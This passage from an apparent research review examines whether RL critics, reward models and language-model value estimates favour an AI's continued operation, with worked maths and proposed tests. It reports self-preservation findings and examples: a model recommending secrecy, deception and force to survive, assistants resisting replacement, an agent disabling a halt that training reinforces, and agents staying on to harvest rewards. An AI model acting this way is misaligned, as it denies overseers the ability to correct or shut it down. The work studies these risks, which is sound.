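| Nearby cows, stored food, health | Cows add most when both levels are low | 9,692 | 83% | 23% |
| Diamond, iron pickaxe | Highest estimate with both present | 3,483 | 96% | 25% |
| Iron, stone pickaxe | Highest estimate with both present | 6,567 | 88% | 25% |
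| Ripeness of a plant | Higher estimate when ripe | 1,883 | 99% | 50% |
| Early and late inventories, swapped | Late inventory lowers both estimates | 10,000 | 89% | 25% |

These results support the second claim for bodily state, since the estimate depends on health and on stored food and water. It is harder to say whether it depends on them because the episode might end. With health at 2, cutting stored water from 9 to 0 made nearby water more valuable in 98% of states. With stored water at 0, cutting health from 9 to 2 made nearby water more valuable in 86% of states. The second comparison is more directly relevant to dying, because an agent with no stored water loses health at either health level but is close to death only when its health is 2.

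The health rewards could also explain that comparison. An agent at health 2 that drinks can regain up to seven points, worth 0.7 before discounting, while an agent at full health has nothing to regain. The researchers took the first suitable state in each episode, which would often come before the agent's first drink, an achievement worth 1. A thirsty agent is more likely to drink soon and earn that reward, which also complicates the comparison. A cleaner experiment would train an agent with no health rewards and apply the edits only after its first drink. Any remaining value of water would then have to come from a longer episode and the achievements it makes possible.

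The critic's estimate also depends heavily on how much reward is left. It starts high, drops as the agent collects achievements, and stays near zero for most of the later part of the episode. Because the agent has no memory, Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic's estimate relied on the inventory as a sign of progress. They took two states from each episode, one a fifth of the way through and one at four fifths, and swapped their inventories. In 89% of episodes, the estimate for both scenes was lower with the late inventory than with the early one.

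Carrying a pickaxe doesn't bring the agent closer to death, so the inventory affects the value estimate through the remaining reward, not the risk of stopping. The inventory would still help a probe predict how much time is left, as the number of parcels would for the delivery robot.

### Why leaving can pay

A low value for continuing can coincide with ending the episode, as in the 69% of episodes that ended in lava. The median episode lasted 632 steps, and only five of the 10,000 episodes reached the 10,000-step cap. Entering lava does not reduce reward, whereas starvation and combat first reduce health, which lowers reward by 0.1 per point lost.

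Consider an agent at full health that has completed every achievement. It can earn more only by regaining health, and it has to lose health before it can regain any. If it loses a point now and regains it ten steps later, the discounted total is

−0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ −0.01

The sum is negative for any delay because the loss always comes first. Entering lava gives 0, which is slightly better than even staying healthy with nothing left to achieve.

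The advantage of entering lava grows when supplies run out. If the agent is going to lose all nine points of health, one now and another every ten steps, its return is about −0.62, compared with 0 for entering lava. The recorded exits fit this pattern. Just before entering lava, the agent's food, water or energy was at two or below in 99% of cases, but its health was still full in 57%.

The agent also ended episodes in lava when there was more to achieve. It collected a diamond in only 35% of episodes, and lava ended 64% of the episodes without a diamond, compared with 78% of those with one. Discounting helps explain this too. In one episode that Naderi and colleagues illustrate, the agent had nearly every achievement except the diamond by step 300 and found the diamond at step 610. At step 300, the diamond's reward of 1 was discounted to 0.99³¹⁰ ≈ 0.04, less than the value of a single point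 of health. The rewards and the discount factor are enough to explain the behaviour, though Naderi and colleagues describe the agent as depressed and its exits as suicide.

They then trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for any death, including death in lava. It no longer ended its episodes this way, and it did better on the two hardest achievements, eating a ripe plant and collecting a diamond. In the starvation example, entering lava is now worth −2. Starving slowly costs 0.62 in lost health plus the same penalty eighty steps later, for a total of

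−0.62 − 2 × 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ −1.52

Even an agent certain to starve would therefore do better to wait. Changing the value of death relative to continuing was enough to reverse the preference, as with the idealised agents of Martin and colleagues.

Both Crafter agents came from a single training seed, so an agent from another run might have developed a different habit. The comparison between them is also imperfect, because the first network was a snapshot from a run ten times as long, with a learning rate that fell more slowly. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of research tools for the same game, provides independent support for the behaviour. Its expert agent, when trained without a death penalty, also ended episodes early once it could unlock no more achievements. With a penalty, it survived longer and scored higher. This makes it less likely that the lava deaths were an accident of one seed, but it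 isn't evidence about what the critic computed.

### Did the critic's estimate cause the exits?

There is a plausible route from the critic's estimate to the exits, through the difference δ that strengthens or weakens each action during training. When the agent enters lava, the reward is 0 and the next state is worth 0, so

δ = −V(s)

If the critic's estimate for the current state is −0.05, entering lava gives a δ of +0.05 and becomes more likely in future, whereas an estimate of +0.05 makes it less likely.

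The negative estimates in 72% of the states just before lava are consistent with this route, but in the other 28% the rule would have discouraged the step or had no effect on it. We would also need to know how often the estimate is negative when the agent stays. It may often be, because the estimate hovers around zero late in an episode. If 65% of all late states had negative estimates, finding them in 72% of states before an exit would be weak evidence. It would be better to compare states beside lava where the agent stepped in with similar states where it walked past.

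Training might also have produced the exits without a critic. REINFORCE, which needs no learned value function, compares the returns of whole runs. Among runs with little left to achieve, those that ended in lava would score better than those that ended in starvation, so REINFORCE would also make the exit more likely. Retraining the Crafter agent with REINFORCE would show whether the critic's estimates were necessary. Those estimates cannot trigger the exit in the trained agent, because the actor does not use them to choose actions.

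### Endings that raise the estimate

In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps through a level full of hazards to reach a coin. Hitting a hazard or touching the coin ends the attempt, but only the coin gives a reward. A critic that lowered its estimate before any ending would lower it before both.

Critics trained on the game CoinRun do not represent the agent's own continued operation. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced a CoinRun agent's value estimate back to the objects on screen. Because the coin is the only reward, the estimate amounts to the discounted probability of finishing the level. Coins raised it, and buzzsaws and enemies lowered it. It rose from 95% to 98% for one step when the network mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin, and fell from 94% to 85% when the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

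The same study linked these features to behaviour. The policy and the value estimate share most of their layers, and the researchers edited the weights to make the network partly blind to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, the share lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. The original network lost 32% of levels to invisible buzzsaws, so the edited network must still have had other ways of detecting them. This is good evidence that the network uses a feature that predicts one kind of ending. It supports the second claim only for continued running as a means, because an agent that hits a buzzsaw also fails to get the coin.

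When an episode ends in success, a critic can have an equally clear continuation feature with the opposite effect, giving lower estimates when more steps remain. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied Ninja, a similar game with a reward of 10 at the end of each level. They compared two levels with nearly the same opening scene, which their agent finished in 24 and 50 steps. Discounted at γ = 0.99, the final reward would be worth 7.9 at the start of the short level and 6.1 at the start of the long one. The critic also gave the short level the higher estimate, and within a level its estimate rose almost in a straight line as the agent advanced.

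This critic's estimate therefore tracked how many steps the episode had left, and it was highest just before the end. A probe for time left would probably succeed, but it would be wrong to conclude that the critic favoured a longer run. The critic also seems to have memorised how long the levels were, since their opening scenes did not show this. The agent had trained on only 200 levels, and the critic could learn to recognise them by their backgrounds. When an agent was trained on 10,000 levels, the estimate did not rise in the same straight line. Hilton and colleagues likewise saw a smoothly rising estimate after training on only 100 CoinRun levels, and suspected that the network had memorised the time to the end.

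### Where the actor and critic disagree

An actor does not always move towards states that its critic rates more highly, which limits how well the critic's estimates predict behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) found an example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a CoinRun agent on levels where the coin always lay beside a wall at the far end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

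To see what the critic had learned, the researchers measured its estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no detectable difference, but the estimates were much higher at the end of the level. A map of which parts of the image influenced the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. In training, when the agent stood by that wall, it was about to receive the reward and finish the episode.

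The researchers then made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time, although in a typical run the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and was lower afterwards. The critic had learned something closer to "be at the wall" than the actor, which had learned something like "go right". An actor that followed the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall or come back after passing through it.

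Neither the actor nor the critic had received any feedback about the space beyond the wall, because training episodes always ended before the agent could enter it. Their disagreement means that a high estimate for continuing in an unfamiliar shutdown scenario would be weak evidence about what the actor will do there. It doesn't show that critics are poor guides in familiar situations.

### When the actor needs to track time

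Even in familiar situations, an actor and a critic need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent earns more for correctly accepting or rejecting a part than for a mistake, and accepting a defective part ends the episode. Choosing the right action requires only information about whether the current part is defective, but predicting the return requires the number of parts remaining.

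If the policy received only the information the critic needs, it could track how much work remained but could not distinguish good parts from bad ones. Its best strategy would be to reject every part, since rejecting a part never ends the episode early. The agent would prolong every run to collect later rewards because it lacked the information to make better choices, without assigning any value to running for its own sake.

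Garcin and colleagues found a similar division of information in agents trained on 16 video games. When the actor and critic had separate networks instead of a shared one, the critic's representation contained 35% more information about which level the agent was in, and the actor's contained 20% less. The agent's observations also contained more information about value, apparently because the critic's estimates had steered the policy towards situations that provided it. A continuation feature in a critic could therefore affect behaviour indirectly, by changing the data the actor trains on.

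Some actors can do without information about how much time is left. Raileanu and Fergus trained one so that its features would not show which of two moments in an episode came first. On new levels, it scored 163.7 and a version without this restriction scored 162.3, on a scale where a standard agent scores 100. The difference is well within the variation between runs, so training the actor not to encode progress through the level did not measurably lower its score.

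In other tasks, time matters a great deal. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained agents to find a red ball in a small maze within 32 steps. The reward for success fell from 0.97 at step 1 to 0.13 at step 31. On new maps, an agent with a recurrent network succeeded in 95% of episodes, while a smaller agent without memory succeeded in 62%. When the memoryless agent received the current step number as an input, its success rate rose to 91%.

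A linear probe predicted the step number from the recurrent network's state with an R² of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect. A probe on the same network before training scored 0.52, so more than half of that accuracy came from the way a recurrent state drifts as inputs arrive rather than from training. Reveron-Fonseca suggests that a critic that can't tell which step it is on guides the actor less accurately, because it averages over early and late steps.

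The step number looks like a continuation feature, but it may matter because the reward shrinks over time, which alone would make the step number useful. Training treated the 32-step limit as a truncation, so the agent's targets did not drop to zero when time ran out. Separating the two explanations would require testing a reward that ignores time, which Reveron-Fonseca did not do. The actor and critic also share the recurrent state, so the probe cannot show which of them uses the step number.

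### What an estimate predicts about ending or prolonging an episode

We can't tell from a high or low value estimate alone whether an agent will prolong its episode. The Ninja agent's estimate was highest just before it finished a level, which ended the episode. The Crafter agent's estimate was usually below zero just before it entered lava, which also ended the episode.

The estimate becomes more informative once we know what ending pays. Suppose an agent can end the episode now for a return of e, or continue for an expected return of c. If its policy ends the episode with probability p, the correct value of its state is

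V = p × e + (1 − p) × c

In the original Crafter game, entering lava gives an e of 0, so a correct estimate is negative only if c is negative. For example, if p is 0.5 and c is −0.1, V is −0.05. If the agent is certain to enter the lava, V is 0, however low c is. If the critic is accurate, a negative estimate beside lava therefore means that continuing is expected to lose reward and that the agent would do better to enter the lava. With the death penalty, e is −2, and the same estimate of −0.05 means that the agent should stay out of the lava.

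For the foraging agent, e is 0 and c is always positive while it lives. Its estimate also falls as it nears death, but the agent always gains by eating and carrying on. So a low estimate can come before either an attempt to survive or a voluntary exit, depending on whether c is greater or less than e. The difference c − e is also the most reward an agent should give up to keep running.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* compared two critics on a simulated body driven by muscles. Every agent had one critic for the task and another for survival alone, and the researchers varied which one guided the actor. The estimated survival rate was 69.1% with the task critic and 68.3% with the survival critic, a difference within the margin of error. The survival critic also led to more muscle effort and more violations of operating limits. The task reward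 already included a fixed amount per step, minus penalties, so its critic also favored staying in operation, much as the survival critic did. Critics with quite different targets can therefore produce agents with similar lifespans, so lifespan alone does not show which kind of critic trained an agent.

The late Crafter states are the most informative for the third claim because little reward remains in them. If the critic added even 0.01 for each further step of running, its estimate for an agent with several hundred steps left would be almost 1 higher. The estimates were close to zero and often negative, so any such addition was probably much smaller, unless the critic also overestimated the losses ahead.

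## What reward models can learn about an AI's own continuation

A game-playing agent's critic responds to endings because an ending changes how much reward lies ahead. A reward model for a language model scores a response that is already complete, so it has no future reward to estimate. If its scores favour an AI that stays in operation, that preference must come from the judges' choices it was trained on or from the language model it was built from.

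### Training on pairs of responses

To build a reward model, engineers usually take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score. They then train it on judges' choices between pairs of responses to the same prompt, by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss,

loss = −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response)

where σ is again the logistic function and gives the probability that the model assigned to the judge's actual choice. The loss is small when the model expected that choice.

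Suppose a company tells its assistant that another system will replace it on Friday, and asks for a handover plan. Response A supplies the plan, while response B argues that the change is too risky. The judge chooses A, but the untrained reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.7, so it gives the judge's choice a probability of σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. Training raises A's score and lowers B's, and the gradient of the loss with respect to each score has magnitude 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. Once the scores reach 1.5 and −0.5, the probability is 0.88, the loss is 0.13 and the gradient's magnitude is 0.12.

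If 70 of 100 judges choose response A over response B, the loss is lowest when A scores ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85 higher than B. The gap between two scores therefore measures how consistently judges prefer one response, not how much better they think it is.

A reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses being compared, so scores of 11.5 and 9.5 give the same loss as 1.5 and −0.5. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) accordingly warns that a score has no meaning in absolute terms. We therefore can't treat a high score for a text in which an AI refuses to be shut down as evidence of anything until we compare it with the score of another response to the same prompt.

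### A score without a future

Unlike a critic's training target, the Bradley-Terry loss has no next state, discount factor or stopping probability. A response gets the same score whether the company deletes the AI a second later or runs it for years. The AI's continued operation can affect the score only through what is in the text, such as an argument against being replaced or, in a record of an agent's actions, a command that disables a shutdown script.

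A feature that responds to such text is not quite a continuation feature, because it tracks what a response contains and not whether the AI will keep running. It can still change what an AI does after training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the policy that training approaches:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

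Here β sets how strongly training follows the reward model. Suppose an AI resists replacement in 10% of its responses, β is 1, and resisting scores 2 points more than accepting. The odds of resisting rise from 1:9 to about 7.4:9, so the AI now resists 45% of the time. If resisting scores 2 points less, the rate falls to about 1.5%.

### Where a preference could come from

Judges may like responses in which an AI shows some attachment to its own existence, or they may not notice the attachment. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues, who found that language models expressed more desire to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback. This suggests that the reward models of the time favoured such text or something correlated with it.

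In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked a model trained only on human judgments of helpfulness what it would do if others might take away something essential to its survival. Its typical answer recommended secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force. A judge looking for a direct and complete answer could easily prefer this to an evasive one without meaning to endorse self-preservation in an AI.

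Resistance to shutdown can also look like good advice. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) lists typical objections, such as transition risks, sunk costs and the loss of institutional memory. A careful consultant might raise the same points about replacing any software, so judges may reward them as signs of thoroughness. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that preference training can amplify self-preserving text when it appears in higher-quality responses, because a judge's choice records which response is better but not why.

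The preference might also come from the language model on which a reward model is built, before any training on the judges' choices. Christian and colleagues examined ten open reward models built on two families of language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Gemma-based models tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words before any preference training.

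Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings, to rule out differences in training data as the cause. The gap narrowed early in training, then persisted even after about 77,000 preference pairs. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. Fiction contains many machines that resist being switched off, so a base model could plausibly pass on an association between AI and self-preservation in the same way. But nobody has shown this, and a reward model's preference for the word "freedom" is not evidence of it.

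### Features found inside reward models

Two groups have used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, to see what reward models respond to. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the autoencoder into the reward model itself. They first trained it on activations from the middle layer of a Llama model, using only the last token of each sentence, where a language model often gathers information about the sentence as a whole. They then discarded the later layers and computed the reward as a weighted sum of the features:

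score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where z is how active a feature is and w is its learned weight. In this design, which they call SARM, anyone can see from the sign of w whether a feature raises or lowers the score.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a description of each feature from the passages that activated it. Features for ethical considerations and for calculations and programming had positive weights, while features for offensive language and for harmful advice had negative ones. Changing the weight of one safety-related feature raised the scores of good responses to safety prompts and barely affected other scores. The largest version of the reward model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of agreement with known preferences, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model of similar origin.

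The feature descriptions are less precise than the arithmetic. One of the three passages that illustrate the "ethical considerations" feature is a stock closing line inviting the user to ask further questions. A feature with a label such as "AI self-preservation" would also need checking, since it might respond to any sentence in which an assistant refers to itself.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, analysed conventional reward models after training. They trained models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs concerned with safety, then split their activations into 16,384 features. To find the relevant ones, they added up each feature's activity over all chosen responses (h⁺) and all rejected responses (h⁻), and calculated

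s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average total activity of a feature, which keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If h⁺ is 300, h⁻ is 100 and C is 100, then s is 0.4. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety, and 32 of them received the top rating. On a random sample of 500 features, its ratings matched those of human annotators more than 80% of the time.

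Shi and colleagues used these 32 features to find the 4% of training pairs in which the chosen response looked least safe relative to the rejected one. Retraining without those pairs raised the smaller model's score on a safety test from 92.3 to 94.2, whereas removing a random 4% raised it only to 93.0. The gains are modest, but they suggest that the features capture something the reward model learns from.

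The top-ranked feature also shows that such contrasts are hard to interpret. GPT-4o described it as tracking content that engages in or promotes harm, but its score of 0.59 means it was more active in the chosen responses, which were generally safer. It may become active when an answer names a harm in order to refuse a request. A shutdown feature could be similarly ambiguous, becoming active both when an AI accepts shutdown and when it argues against it.

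Neither group looked for features about the AI itself, and neither describes any. This is weak evidence that no such features exist. Shi and colleagues' method finds only what distinguishes chosen from rejected responses in its data. If few of the pairs involve shutdown, a feature for resisting shutdown would rank low even if it strongly affected the score whenever shutdown came up.

Another difficulty is that features separating rewarded from unrewarded text may reflect the text's form. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a Llama language model's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions to reasoning problems. A selected set of features separated the two groups well, with a silhouette score of 0.79 (1 is perfect separation and 0 is none), but the score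 with all features was 0.005.

The features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions but only 69% of the low-reward ones. A simple classifier reached an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing, using only length, whether there was a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section had a proper ending. The activations came from a language model, not a reward model, but the same problem would arise with the handover request. Response A contains the plan the company asked for and response B does not, so a feature that separates them may only track whether the assistant did the task.

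### The closest existing test

No published study appears to have compared a reward model's scores for matched, full-length responses that accept and resist shutdown, or to have searched a reward model for features about the AI's own continuation. Kundu and colleagues came closest. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmless answer above the risky one on questions about nine traits, including the desires to survive and to avoid being shut down. Most questions gave a statement and asked whether the AI would say it, yes or no.

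One study compared reward models trained on human judgments of helpfulness, or of helpfulness and harmlessness, with one trained to discourage specific traits. To train the latter, a language model chose between responses using four written principles for each trait. The reward model trained this way was clearly better at ranking the harmless answer first. With the same training data, performance on most traits rose sharply between 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. The desire for survival was the easiest trait to detect.

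The result shows that judges' instructions can change how a reward model scores statements about shutdown, but not that the reward model singled out shutdown. A reward model that penalised every stated desire would also have done well on the shutdown questions. Kundu and colleagues also trained reward models on the broad principle of doing what is best for humanity, then used them to train language models. These models expressed less desire for survival, but they also declined to give opinions on almost everything, including immigration.

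### A matched-pair test

A better test would use pairs of full responses that differ only in whether they accept or resist a shutdown. The responses should have the same length and tone, and both should include a complete handover plan, so that the resisting response doesn't lose points for leaving the task undone. The definitions in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* are a good starting point. In an accepting response, the AI judges the decision on its merits and offers to help with the transition, while in a resisting one it argues against the decision with practical-sounding objections.

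The test also needs pairs in which the company is retiring some other system. *SurvAIval* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, found that agents opposed a cost cut in 64% of episodes when it would remove an ordinary tool and in 51% when it would remove the agent. The 51% alone could be mistaken for evidence of self-preservation. The study tested agents, not reward models, but a reward model might have the same general bias towards keeping things as they are.

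The following scores are invented to show how the comparison works.

| System to be retired | Accepting response | Resisting response | Resisting minus accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant itself | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| A spreadsheet tool | 0.9 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

This reward model scores acceptance above resistance in both cases, but the gap is 0.7 smaller when the assistant itself is at stake. By the formula for training with β at 1, that difference would make the odds of resisting about twice what they would be with the tool's gap. If the last column were 0.5 in both rows, the reward model would score resistance higher but would not distinguish the assistant from the tool. The calculation is valid even though scores for different prompts have no common zero, because it compares scores only within a prompt.

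Researchers could then repeat the comparison with nothing left for the assistant to do, as in the two-by-two test for critics. If the 0.7 disappears, it probably reflected the useful work that would be lost. If it remains, the reward model gives higher scores to responses that keep the assistant running even when that serves no other purpose. Researchers could also train reward models from several base language models on the same preference data to see whether the base model contributes to the effect. Finally, they could look for features that distinguish responses that resist from responses that accept only when the assistant itself is at stake, and set the weights of those features to zero in a model like SARM. If these features are responsible, the 0.7 should shrink while unrelated scores stay the same.

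Researchers have tested reward models with hand-made inputs before. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a small grid, where an agent earned 1 for reaching and covering a goal square. The network learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible, which worked on ordinary data because the agent hid the goal by standing on it. The researchers discovered the error when they removed the goal from the scene and the network still predicted a reward close to 1.

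Agents trained on this faulty reward still performed almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a new grid with two goals. So a gap in the matched-pair test would not be enough to predict what an AI will do. Researchers would also need to train a language model on the reward model's scores and check whether the language model resists shutdown more often.

### When rewards for progress keep an agent running

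A reward model can also give an agent a reason to keep running even if it doesn't favour any text about the AI, for example by rewarding a means as if it were an end. Marklund and colleagues analyse this problem using an agent that cycles through three states: waiting, preparation and the goal. The reward is 0 for waiting, −1 for preparation and M for the goal. The agent can leave the waiting state only with probability ε at each step, but it can stay in the preparation state indefinitely.

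With M at 20 and ε at 1/15, an average cycle lasts 17 steps, 15 of them spent waiting, and earns 20 − 1 = 19. That is 1.12 per step, the most the agent can earn. Staying in preparation earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

If the learned reward for preparation is x instead of −1, a full cycle earns (20 + x)/17 per step, while staying in preparation earns x. Staying earns more whenever x is above 1.25, so a mistaken reward just over one sixteenth of the goal reward is enough to produce the worst outcome.

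Marklund and colleagues describe such errors as a mixture of reward and value:

learned reward = (1 − w) × true reward + w × value

The value of preparation relative to waiting is 16.8 here because the agent is one step from the goal. The agent gets stuck in preparation once w exceeds about 0.13. w depends on how judges compare behaviour. If they compare single steps and give full credit for what each step makes possible, w is 1 and the reward model learns the value function instead of the reward. If they compare longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

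Games provide some evidence that a learned reward can lead an agent to prolong its episode even without any reward for survival. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key that would complete the level and end the game. It stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely because it kept receiving learned reward for being close to success.

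The same reasoning applies when shutdown is the goal. Suppose a person gives 10 points for the agent being off, and the reward model has learned to give a bonus of 1 point each time the agent saves a backup in preparation. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, saving backups forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Saving one backup and then shutting down is worth 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so the agent stays on. Any bonus above 10 × (1 − γ) = 0.1 would keep the agent on. With γ at 0.9, the bonus would have to exceed 1.

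Small changes to the rewards reverse this result.

| Reward scheme, γ = 0.99 | Save backups forever | Save one backup, then shut down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per backup, 10 once for shutting down | 100 | 10.9 |
| Only the first three backups count | 2.97 | 10.9 |
| 10 for every step spent off | 100 | 991 |
| Bonus for progress, cancelled if no shutdown follows | 0 | 9.9 |

The argument therefore holds only if the agent can repeat some preparatory step and be rewarded each time, and if the reward for shutdown arrives only once. Terminal states usually give their reward once, but a person who wants the agent off presumably benefits for as long as it stays off.

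The last row uses potential-based shaping, a standard way to reward progress without changing which policy is best. Designers choose a function Φ that measures the agent's progress, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. If Φ is 1 once the backup exists and 0 otherwise, the agent gets 0.99 for making the backup, loses 0.01 for each further step it waits and loses 1 when it shuts down. If it waits forever, these discounted rewards add up to zero. Judges would produce this kind of reward if they penalized delay as consistently as they rewarded progress.

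Judges might also rate each action by how it compares with the best one available. Marklund and colleagues note that this preserves the best policy in theory, because every delay then carries a penalty. They also cite experiments by W. Bradley Knox and colleagues in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated this comparison.

The argument is weaker for a chatbot that receives one score for each finished response, because it cannot go back and collect the score for an earlier part again. It applies more directly to agents that earn rewards throughout a long task, though judges who see a whole run, including the shutdown at the end, have little future reward left to anticipate. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, and they have proved their result only for the three-state example.

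## Value estimates inside language models

A critic, unlike a reward model, has to estimate the final score from a partly written answer. Such estimates can exist in a critic trained for the purpose and in the activations of the language model that writes the answer. Most research on either uses problems with checkable answers, where estimating value amounts to estimating the chance of getting the answer right.

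### One reward at the end

Suppose a language model is solving a math problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The model receives no reward for earlier tokens. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard critic for this setting. Engineers build it like a reward model, from a language model that outputs a single number, but they train it so that this number matches the return.

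With γ at 1, the return from any point in the answer is the final reward, 0 or 1. *Start Classifying* (2026), a paper on training critics, explains that the best estimate is then the probability of eventual success. If the model would finish a half-written answer correctly in 80 of 100 attempts, its value is 0.8.

PPO uses the critic to decide how much credit each token gets. In one version, the credit is the final reward minus the critic's estimate just before the token. If that estimate is 0.8, the token gets +0.2 when the answer is right and −0.8 when it is wrong. In another version, the credit is the change in the estimate, which is the δ of earlier sections. If a faulty step lowers the estimate from 0.8 to 0.1, that step gets −0.7, and the sound steps before it get about zero. A setting, λ (lambda), blends the two versions, where λ = 1 gives the first and λ = 0 gives the second.

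The λ setting affects whether a critic's errors reach the policy. Suppose a critic wrongly adds 0.4 to its estimate whenever the agent is sure to keep running. With λ at 0, an action that secures continued running raises the next estimate by 0.4, so training reinforces the action. With λ at 1, the error enters only through the estimate made before the action, which is the same whatever the model does next. The error then makes training noisier but doesn't, on average, favour running. The experiments in *Start Classifying* used a λ of 1 for the policy because it worked best. A spurious preference for continuing in a critic used this way would have had little direct influence on the model it helped to train.

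### Comparing sampled answers instead

Many recent methods don't use a critic, partly because critics are resource-intensive and hard to train accurately at this scale. A critic is often as large as the policy and, according to *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), roughly doubles the resources needed for training.

GRPO and RLOO instead sample several answers to the same problem and compare their rewards. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other seven answers, so a correct answer gets 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86 and a wrong one gets 0 − 2/7 ≈ −0.29. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, 0.25, and divides by the group's standard deviation, 0.43, which gives about 1.73 and −0.58.

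These methods give every token in an answer the same credit. If the first half of an answer is sound and the second half contains a mistake, training discourages both halves equally. The group average is still a rough value estimate for the problem, but it is calculated from recorded rewards, so no network has to represent it.

A model trained without a critic can still learn to avoid being stopped. If someone halts seven of an agent's eight runs before they finish, and the eighth run disables the halt and earns the reward, GRPO will reinforce everything the eighth run did, including disabling the halt.

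Comparing answers has another cost, which Choi and colleagues analyse. For a fixed total of B answers, with m answers per problem, the noise in each training update is

noise = (W + m × S) / B

where W is the variation between answers to the same problem and S is the variation between problems. Going from one answer per problem to eight multiplies the contribution of S by eight, because the same budget covers an eighth as many problems. They confirmed the effect on a seven-billion-parameter model, and found that it was larger when training mixed several subjects.

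### Critics that reason and critics that classify

Some researchers have tried to make critics useful enough to justify the computing resources they require. Shan and colleagues first tested whether larger critics are better. They fitted critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to the value function of a single fixed model, ten times at each size. The errors were similar at every size but varied sharply between repetitions.

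Their explanation is that a standard critic has to produce its estimate in a single pass through the network, and some value functions may need more sequential computation than one pass allows. Theorists have constructed tasks whose value functions very probably cannot be computed in a single pass. Those tasks are artificial, so the scaling experiment is more direct evidence about mathematics problems.

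Shan and colleagues therefore built a generative critic, which writes out its reasoning and then gives a whole number from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the size of the model under assessment and that model's average success rate, because the value of a half-written answer depends on who will finish it. The critic's own reward is

1 − (r − v)²

where r is the outcome, 0 or 1, and v is the estimate after division by 10. An estimate of 0.8 earns 0.96 if the answer turns out right and 0.36 if it turns out wrong. The critic does best on average by reporting the true probability.

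The trained critic had a mean squared error of 0.051, compared with 0.129 for GPT-5 given the same prompt. It correctly picked the most promising of eight possible next steps 33% of the time, compared with 20% for a standard critic and 12.5% for random guessing. Models trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 50.4% with a standard critic and 50.2% with GRPO. The gain is small for a method that needs about 2.1 times as much computation per training step as ordinary PPO.

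*Start Classifying* keeps the single pass but changes the output. Its critic spreads probability over 101 possible values and outputs the average. During training, the target is a small bell curve around the observed return instead of a single number. On five sets of competition problems, the average success rate of the trained model rose from 15.9% with a standard critic to 18.7%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 38.5% to 48.1%. Training with a critic that classified answers as future successes or failures raised that share to 45.7% but didn't improve the average success rate.

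The standard critic's main fault in these experiments was that it overestimated the chance of success for answers that were likely to fail. If the true chance is 0.2 and the critic estimates 0.5, a success receives a credit of 0.5 instead of 0.8, and a failure receives −0.5 instead of −0.2. In a shutdown test, such an overestimate could be mistaken for value assigned to continued operation.

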